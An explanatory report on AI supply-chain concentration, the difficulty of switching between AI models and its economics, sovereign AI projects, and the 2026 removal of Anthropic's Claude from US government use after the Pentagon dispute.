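Even subsidized plants have been delayed when customers have not committed to buying their output. Intel announced a large site in Ohio in January 2022, with production due in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the opening until 2030 or 2031, saying that it wanted to match spending to demand. Its technology has since improved, and *Wccftech*, cited by TrendForce, reported in July 2026 that the yield of its newest process, 18A, had reached 85 percent. Samsung also slowed work on its plant in Taylor, Texas, for lack of customers. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips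 from Taylor, and Samsung began preparing the plant for production.

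## Who depends on whom for AI?

An insurer that uses an AI model to summarize claims depends on the model's provider and on that provider's suppliers. The provider runs the model in data centers, which it often rents, on processors that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan. The processors use memory from South Korea, and TSMC needs machines from the Netherlands to make the processors. A country can be strong in one of these layers and have almost no capacity in the next.

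### The layers

| Layer | Main suppliers | Concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip tools | ASML (Netherlands); Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Only ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns |
| Processor design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia leads |
| Processor manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | TSMC: 72.5% of contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 |
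| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | These three make nearly all of it |
| Data centers and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US); Alibaba (China) | The three American companies: just over 60% of the cloud market, 2025 |
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (US); Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot (China) | The three American companies: 88% of business spending on model APIs, 2025 |
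| Applications | Microsoft, Salesforce (US); SAP (Germany); thousands of others | Low |

TSMC's share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts it at 73 percent in the first quarter, up from 69 percent at the end of 2024. Both figures include simple chips for cars and appliances, and TSMC's share of AI processors is higher.

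The cloud figure is an estimate by Synergy Research Group. The model figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Shares of the model market change quickly. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025.

Suppliers are much harder to replace at some layers of the AI supply chain than at others. A rival would need many years to match ASML's chipmaking machines, while a company can often replace its AI note-taking software within weeks. ASML in turn depends on the United States, because it builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019.

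### Who deals with whom

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) tries to map which companies rely on one another, which market shares do not show. For each of 36 model developers and each month since November 2022, a program searched Google for news of partnerships, deals and investments and downloaded the pages. A language model then read every page twice and recorded who supplied, funded or regulated whom. After cleaning, more than 13,000 documents yielded 4,520 organizations and 37,472 ties. The researchers tried to verify 50 of the relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found one wrong detail and could not check the other four.

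The best-connected tenth of companies held 80 percent of the ties between companies. The figure was about 85 percent for both computing hardware and models, and 71 percent for data. Cen and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share of the ties. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of companies with equal shares that would produce it, so an index of 0.1 is equivalent to ten equal companies. The hardware network contains 740 companies, but its index is 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal companies. The model network contains 1,204 companies, and its index is equivalent to about 28.

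These figures count ties regardless of their dollar value, so a pilot project counts as much as a $14 billion order for chips. Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. The starting list of companies also shaped the result. All 15 of the best-connected companies were on it, as one would expect when a program searches for them by name every month.

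TSMC was not on the list, so its high rank is more informative. The researchers ranked organizations from upstream to downstream using a method that treats each supply tie as a spring pushing the supplier one step above the customer, then looks for the arrangement that strains the springs least. TSMC ranked highest among organizations with at least 50 ties. The US government, its agencies and its military were near the bottom, along with India. ASML, which supplies TSMC, was not in the top six, probably because news about model developers seldom mentions it.

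Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give mixed results. The share held by the top tenth of companies has risen since late 2023, but the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which points to less concentration. Both can happen when many newcomers arrive with only one or two ties each.

The map also shows dependence that a buyer may not notice. IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, so a bank that buys a tool from IBM may rely on OpenAI without having a contract with it. Carmakers were in the same position when they bought finished motors without knowing where the magnets came from. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, adds that one company can be its customer's infrastructure supplier, investor and competitor at once.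 Google has all three of these relationships with Anthropic.

### How much people use AI

In the Census Bureau's latest business survey, 25.0 percent of American workplaces use AI and 28.2 percent expect to use it within six months, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share using AI ranged between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau broadened its question that month to cover AI in any business function.

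*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year when it counted every firm equally, and 32 percent when it weighted firms by their number of employees. Use also varies by industry and exceeds 60 percent in computing and publishing.

In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily, according to a Gallup survey (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing. A separate study involving Gallup found that 28 percent use AI at least weekly (Chalfant 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

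Most of this use does not yet amount to strategic dependence. An office where people consult a chatbot a few times a year could stop tomorrow with little effect. Software companies are closer to the position that worries Stetskov and Nadella. They got there within four years of ChatGPT's release, whereas American manufacturers took about forty years to move abroad.

### The United States

The leading AI providers are based in the United States, so the US government can tax and regulate them, and American customers have little reason to fear that a foreign government will cut off their access. In AI models, the United States is in a position similar to China's in magnets, and other countries are the customers with reason to worry about being cut off.

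The United States still relies on Asian factories for AI hardware. But a blockade of Taiwan would hurt more slowly than a cutoff from a model, because data centers could keep running on the processors they already have. They would have to stop expanding and, eventually, stop replacing old processors.

American companies are also starting to build AI data centers abroad, which is offshoring in the literal sense. In the United States, power connections can take years, and some counties have imposed moratoriums on new sites. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and capital, and in May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments could gain leverage that would be expensive to undo.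 It compares this risk to Taiwan's hold on chipmaking, but says AI data centers are unlikely to become as concentrated. The sites are also exposed to war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East.

### China

China has its own companies at every layer, but its chipmaking is weaker. Huawei designs AI processors, and SMIC makes them without ASML's best machines. SMIC is growing because of local demand, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that the company narrowed the gap with Samsung in the second quarter. Chinese companies still want American processors. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could get them.

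American manufacturers moved production abroad because foreign suppliers were cheap and seemed reliable, whereas Chinese AI companies never had a reliable American supplier. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and OpenAI blocked API access from China in 2024. These restrictions slowed Chinese developers but also guaranteed customers for China's own models and chips, much as China's 2010 cuts to rare earth exports gave Japan a reason to fund an Australian mine.

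### American companies that use Chinese models

Some American firms have built on Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. In March 2026, Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

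How common this is remains uncertain, because a company that downloads a model does not have to tell anyone. Two estimates from late 2025 are far apart:

- OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of its traffic over a year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks.
- Menlo Ventures put them at about 1 percent of large companies' API use.

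OpenRouter's customers are mostly independent developers and start-ups, and about half of its traffic comes from outside North America. Menlo surveyed larger American businesses, but its figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines. Large firms were therefore probably light users in 2025, and small firms heavier users. Neither estimate covers 2026, when Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3.

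Cen and colleagues mapped supply ties worldwide up to October 2026 and found 67 for DeepSeek and 311 for OpenAI. Together AI, an American company that rents out open-weight models, is also among the top 15 suppliers. A customer of such a company can use a Chinese model without sending any data to China.

A motor factory that relies on Chinese magnets needs new ones every day, but a company that has downloaded a Chinese AI model can keep using it. If Beijing banned further releases, the company would lose only future versions, though its model would gradually fall behind. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call open-weight models a hedge that is more politically exposed than people assume. Washington could also restrict their use, which for an American bank may be a more immediate risk than a Chinese ban.

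### Countries that buy access

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models.

Most dependent countries never had a frontier AI industry, so they cannot lose one the way the United States lost magnet making. They can still lose skill in work that AI now does, such as translation or programming, which some of them export. Britain is closer to the American precedent. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and although many of its researchers stayed in London, control passed to California. In 2024, Germany's Aleph Alpha gave up competing to build large general-purpose models. France still has Mistral, in which ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for a stake of about 11 percent.

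Governments have responded with projects they call sovereign AI. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts 184 of them in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Four-fifths of those launched in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centers. The report also finds that most national models whose base is public are adapted from foreign open-weight models, and three-fifths of those bases are American. Chinese models appear in six countries, including Singapore and Egypt.

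About 40 percent of the national model projects build their models from scratch, but those models are small. Two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (weights), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. They can still be useful: the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, and it translated confidential documents better than one of Meta's models.

### Sovereignty from American vendors

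Much of the equipment and software for these projects comes from the companies that governments hope to rely on less. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined the main sovereign AI offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University policy brief. They conclude that these offers give buyers more control over data and computing but "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate" their dependence.

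The cloud companies sell three kinds of protection:

- The American company keeps running the cloud, stores data locally and lets the customer hold the encryption keys. This guards the data against snooping, but Washington can still order the company to stop. Microsoft and Amazon promise to fight such an order in court, which implies that one could come.
- A local company runs the cloud with American technology. In France, S3NS, which the defense group Thales controls, runs on Google's technology. This makes it harder for American authorities to demand data, but the local company still needs Google's software.
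- The customer runs a system that is disconnected from the vendor's network, and sometimes from the internet. This should survive a cutoff longest, though it would stop improving.

Nvidia sells whole data centers and had projects in 25 countries by June 2026. Sovereign AI, which countries build to have AI under their own control, brings in roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue. A country that later switched to AMD or Intel processors would have to rewrite much of its software. OpenAI offers local access to models that the buyer cannot inspect or own, and in 2026 it chose to shelve its data center project in Britain.

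Meinhardt and colleagues used public information about a few flagship products, so they cannot say how often buyers end up worse off. They also credit the programs with giving some local developers their first access to advanced processors. Their point about jurisdiction does not depend on the sample, because all five vendors are American and subject to US export controls.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that seeking independence could do more harm than dependence. He counts 193 countries without a frontier developer to tax or regulate. If AI transforms the economy, American voters can demand a share of the gains, but voters elsewhere have no such claim. He also expects American companies and officials to ration access because they worry about misuse, rivals copying their models and a shortage of computing power.

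Leicht uses the offshoring comparison to argue against protecting domestic AI. He argues that a country that favors weak domestic models raises costs for every firm that uses them, then has to protect those firms too, and falls further behind. South Korea and Taiwan managed to protect industries and later reopen, he notes, because they were growing faster than the rest of the world, which Europe is not. He recommends that governments offer land and electricity for American data centers in return for guaranteed access, and strengthen what AI developers need from them, such as ASML's machines or Korean memory.

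Brookings' worry about data centers in the Gulf supports part of this, since it assumes that hosting them gives a country leverage. Leicht's case is weaker on China, which built a competitive industry without access to the best American models, although few countries have its engineers or its home market. Leicht also assumes that frontier models will stay valuable. If a model several months old does most jobs well enough, a country loses little by settling for one. Leicht answers that in cyberattacks or financial trading, no model is good enough regardless of what others have, because an opponent may have a better one. This is persuasive for those fields, but much less so for work like processing insurance claims.

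## How easily can users switch AI models, and who keeps the profits?

On the marketplace OpenRouter, a customer can replace one AI model with another by changing one string of text in a program. If switching were always that easy, no provider could keep an unhappy customer for long. But most companies that rely on a model have built other things around it, which they must check, adapt or rebuild before they can switch.

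### What a change of model involves

| Part | What the customer has to do |
| --- | --- |
| API call | Point the software at another address and change the model's name |
| Prompts | Check the written instructions that go with each request, and rewrite those the new model follows badly |
| Tests | Run the firm's own questions through the new model and grade the answers |
| Tool connections | Reconnect the databases and programs that the model can use, and check that it uses them correctly |
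| Fine-tuned models | Train again from the original examples, because providers of closed models keep the tuned weights |
| Security approval | Review privacy, licensing, compliance and where the data goes |
| Staff habits | Learn what the new model does well and where it makes mistakes |

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes one such move at Verint, an American maker of customer-service software. Verint's system answers questions for call center staff and handles about 5.3 million chats a month in six regions of the world. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that was nearing retirement.

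Verint first ruled out many models during security approval because of bias, licensing terms or the cost of keeping data inside customers' own regions, which left eleven candidates. Two of them, both from OpenAI, could not reliably answer in the XML format the product requires. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the engineers added examples of correct output to the prompt.

Grading the answers was harder. Three people marked 146 answers by hand, and the engineers used those marks to check several automatic graders. On the company's own questions, the best grader accepted 90.5 percent of the correct answers but also 37.5 percent of the wrong ones. These errors make two models look more alike than they are. If the grader passes 85 percent of one model's answers and 75 percent of another's, the measured difference is 10 points, but the real one is about 19, because 10 ÷ (0.905 −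 0.375) ≈ 19. Casey and colleagues corrected for these errors before comparing the models.

Five candidates were accurate and fast enough. The most accurate, a newer Anthropic model, cost more and was not available in every region, so Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and an Amazon model for handling files. The replacement was cheaper and faster than the old model, and at least as good. Rewriting the prompt for the Amazon model brought no clear improvement. Engineers moving an application called Tursio to newer models had more trouble, and their prompts grew from a few lines to a page, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025).

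Verint has to move more than a dozen products to new models about every twelve months because providers keep retiring old ones. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that developers stop serving a model version after a median of 16 months and usually give final notice at about 11 months. An American company that bought its circuit boards in Asia could go for decades without having to change suppliers. AI customers get regular practice at switching models, although the easiest switch is to the same provider's next model.

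In early 2026 the IBM Institute for Business Value and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 71 percent thought replacing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. According to iStart's *AI promise meets lock-in reality*, 75 percent of those who had switched or tried to in the previous two years found it difficult because of problems with moving data, retesting models, compliance and technical lock-in. IBM has an interest in these findings because it sells software for managing AI from many vendors, and "difficult" can mean anything from a month of disruption to a failed project. Still, the Pentagon also allowed months to change providers in 2026.

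*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that relying on an AI provider locks a firm in less than ordinary business software does, because several providers offer comparable models and the firm's own code stays portable. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how switching is harder for a customer that has fitted its data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one company's whole range of products. The difficulty of switching therefore depends a good deal on how the customer bought AI. A firm that wrote its own software and rents only the model can switch more easily than one that uses the AI built into its office suite.

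### How quickly buyers move

Zhang and colleagues tracked every model version sold on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They used each version's price and the number of tokens it served to calculate its weekly share of revenue, then compared this with independent test scores. The typical frontier model lost half its share within twelve weeks of its launch period and had about 4 percent of its original share left a year later. Leading models faced a new rival of similar or better quality more than once every two weeks.

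They estimated the speed of switching with this equation:

ln s(t) = 0.88 ln s(t−1) + 0.12 ln s*

Here s(t) is a model's share of use in week t, and s* is the share it would have if everyone could switch at once. Each week buyers close 12 percent of the remaining gap between the logarithms of s(t) and s*, so half the gap closes in about five and a half weeks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to the work of testing a new model and adapting software to it.

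These buyers care much more about quality than price. An advantage of one standard deviation in test scores multiplies a model's share by about fifteen, while halving its price raises the share by only about 60 percent. The 60 percent figure is probably too low, because expensive models often have strengths that the tests don't measure.

OpenRouter's customers are also the ones most likely to switch, and its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. Those companies seem to switch much less. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 11 percent of business teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

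Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage data from OpenRouter and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90 percent of their requests to a single model, so their other models were not yet a second source. Some firms probably used several models from only one provider, because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time.

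Researchers disagree about where a new model's users come from. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mainly from the previous Claude, while two Google models seemed to bring in new use without taking it from other models. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, attribute about four-fifths of an older model's lost share to newer models from rival companies. Fradkin also found that Claude kept its customers although a Google model cost less and scored better on a coding test. He suggests that Claude may have had qualities the test missed, a stronger brand, or a better fit with coding tools.

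Growth may explain much of this difference. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. A model could lose over nine-tenths of its share and still earn nearly as much as before, because most of the new work went to other models. A provider can therefore lose its market lead even if its customers are satisfied and few of them leave.

### Falling prices

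Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of quality falls by about 71 percent a year.

Customers get this saving only if they switch models, because providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. A buyer who stays with the same model pays the old price until the provider retires it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, both heavily used, even became more expensive after customers had adopted them.

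Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. The researchers suggest that the tests miss real differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy, support and reputation.

### How far behind the fallback is

A customer who loses access to a frontier model, or no longer wants to pay for one, can switch to an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects regular estimates of how many months these models lag behind the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same comparison on 17 benchmarks. It finds a wider gap when the test questions are private, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public questions.

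Sasha Baker, who runs national security policy at OpenAI, and Tarun Chhabra, who has the same job at Anthropic, gave their own estimates for Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones. They were speaking in 2026 on *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from the Freeman Spogli Institute.

| What the estimate covers | Gap | Source |
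| --- | --- | --- |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese models overall, mid-2026 | about 6 months (Baker), 6–9 months (Chhabra) | Freeman Spogli Institute |

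Epoch AI put the gap in general capability at about three months in October 2025, so the overall gap has widened slightly. The gap in cybersecurity shrank during 2026, according to an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model ranked third on a broad index of test scores, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

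In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times.

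The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the scores suggest. Even so, a model that lags by some months can do slightly worse on one task and fail completely at another.

### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes if each takes up one byte. A recent Nvidia processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need ten of them to run the model at all, or five if each weight took up half a byte. Qwen3-32B, the model Verint chose, has 32 billion weights and fits on one processor.

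Most companies would rent the model from a specialist host. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published the weights under a license that lets other companies run them. Having many hosts makes any one of them easy to replace, but their service varies. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) finds almost no correlation (0.05) between price and accuracy among hosts serving the same models. Some cheap hosts were as accurate as the best, and others were much less accurate. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that hosts also limit how much text a model can read at once, which can rule out work such as reviewing long contracts.

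Kimi K3 was not especially cheap either. It costs less per token than its closest American rivals but uses many more tokens to reach an answer. According to Taboga, running one full set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast as either rival. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a time because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

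### Where the gap matters

Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly buyers respond to quality in each kind of work. An advantage of one standard deviation in quality multiplies a model's share of programming work by about twenty, but its share of trivia by less than two. A frontier model loses half its share of programming work in nine weeks, but none of its share of translation during its first year. Demirer and colleagues found that most use on OpenRouter in late 2025 went to models well below the frontier, and that translators were content with some of the weakest.

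A company that mainly translates documents could probably fall back on an open-weight model with little loss. A software company would notice the difference at once, because one early mistake by a programming agent may waste the rest of a long task. Leicht points out that the gap between open-weight and leading models matters most in fields with an opponent, such as cybersecurity.

### Sofi's answer to Nadella

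If customers can replace a model this easily, its maker should struggle to charge much for it. Sofi accepts this and asks who would then get the money. He describes Nadella's advice as an old business strategy, "commoditize your complement". A complement is something people buy to use with a product, such as fuel for a car. When the complement gets cheaper, customers have more to spend on the product. Microsoft once licensed its MS-DOS operating system to every maker of personal computers. The makers competed on price, while Microsoft kept the profits from the software.

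In Sofi's account, AI models are now the complement to Microsoft's product, the cloud. Azure earned more than $75 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while one estimate puts Microsoft's income from its Copilot AI products at $2 billion to $4 billion. Azure's catalog offers over 11,000 models, and Microsoft supplies the platform whichever model the customer picks.

Sofi uses the iPhone 7 as evidence against Nadella. Apple kept 42 percent of the phone's price and Chinese labor got 1 percent, because Apple could switch assemblers, while the assemblers had no substitute for Apple. Sofi argues that if models become interchangeable, their makers will be in the assemblers' position, and the cloud will be like a port that everyone's goods must pass through. The comparison somewhat understates the factories' share, since the 1 percent covers only workers' wages, not the factory owners' earnings. It is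 also of little use for judging the most advanced models, which few companies can make.

His evidence on the cloud is stronger. Moving a mature system to another cloud can mean rebuilding the software that handles its data and retraining the people who run it. After a two-year investigation, Britain's competition regulator concluded that technical barriers, software licenses and fees for taking data out keep customers with their existing providers. In 2026 the European Commission said Microsoft and Amazon should be subject to its rules for dominant platforms, citing lock-in and high switching costs, as CIO Dive reported. The EU will ban the fees for taking data out from January 2027, but the ban won't reduce the cost of rebuilding.

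Baker describes a similar strategy in China. Alibaba can give its models away, she said, because they bring businesses to its cloud.

### The case for the model makers

Customers still pay high prices for the leading AI companies' closed models, and an open-weight model at a tenth of the price has not driven those prices down. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that models costing 10 percent less get only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. It concludes that closed providers keep their pricing power for the work that matters most.

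High prices have not yet led to high profits. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model loses its value so fast that it has to earn that value back within about four months. They estimate that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough, after paying to run its models, to cover that loss. The estimate for OpenAI depends on counting the cost of serving free users. Much of the money goes to the companies that supply chips and data centers.

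Taboga compared share prices around two Chinese model releases, which gives a rough idea of who investors expected to lose from a cheaper rival. Nvidia fell 17 percent in January 2025 after the low reported cost of DeepSeek's R1 suggested that AI would need fewer chips. When Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia fell less than 5 percent, and the largest losses were at Zhipu AI (35 percent) and MiniMax (17 percent), two Chinese companies that mainly sell models. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have many other businesses, hardly moved. Taboga warns that other news, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, affected prices on the same days. The pattern still fits his argument that open-weight models move profits toward companies that own something else customers need.

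Model makers also sell finished products, sometimes in competition with their own customers. Anthropic supplies models to makers of programming tools and also sells its own tool, Claude Code. A rival tool pays Anthropic's price for every token, while Anthropic pays only what the model costs to run. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models how a provider in this position could squeeze its customers. In its model, the danger is greatest for products built around one model's special features, and smaller where software can send requests to several providers. Cursor partly escaped this danger by building its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

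Providers may also gain from the leak of know-how that Nadella described. Taboga counts records of customers' use among the advantages of established companies, but doubts how long that advantage will last, because model makers can also lose know-how through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Chhabra estimates that without distillation, Anthropic's lead over Chinese models would be about 18 months instead of six to nine. He was arguing for government action against distillation, so he had reason to make the loss look large.

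Francis (2026), the head of a company that sells AI to police forces, fears that American AI companies will be the next industry to decline, after steel mills and tire factories. A company that hosts a free Chinese model can charge less than the leading labs because it does not pay for training, which he says can be over half of such a lab's computing costs. This reverses Nadella's comparison by making the AI providers the threatened manufacturers. The evidence so far does not support Francis's fear, since Taboga found that use of open-weight models rose sharply in the eighteen months after DeepSeek R1, but so did use of closed ones.

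## What happened when access to AI models was cut off?

In 2026 the US government twice stopped people from using Anthropic models that they had already built into their work. In February it began removing Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from its own agencies and the military after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use it. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew them from all customers worldwide.

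### Claude on the military's networks

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reported that, until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence.

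Claude's role was narrower than this suggests. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that staff used it much like a chatbot on top of existing software. It was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

Anthropic delivered each model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic could not see what users typed, change the model or shut it down. To provide an update, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested before anyone could use it. The Pentagon was therefore in a stronger position than an ordinary API customer, whose provider can stop answering requests at any moment.

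### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI portal for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

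Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Hegseth answered that a supplier must not have "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

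Both sides accepted that Claude worked well. They disagreed about whether a supplier may set limits that the law does not.

### The removal order

The dispute came to a head within ten days:

- **February 24:** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
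- **February 26:** Amodei refused in public.
- **February 27:** More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the military six months. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside their military work.
- **March 3:** Hegseth signed the formal designation, and Anthropic received it the next day.
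- **March 5:** The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which meant by September 1.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on February 27, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, work that would have come first in a planned migration. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had struggled to make Fogbank, paused projects that used the model.

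The government still made some use of Anthropic's models. In April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the company's new Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws.

### Replacing Claude

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military's classified networks. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later had to amend its agreements, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, regretted rushing a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". One of the changes added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent,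 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Anthropic's products and missed its own deadline. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Maven had switched months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The South Korean news site iNews24 relayed that report and attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

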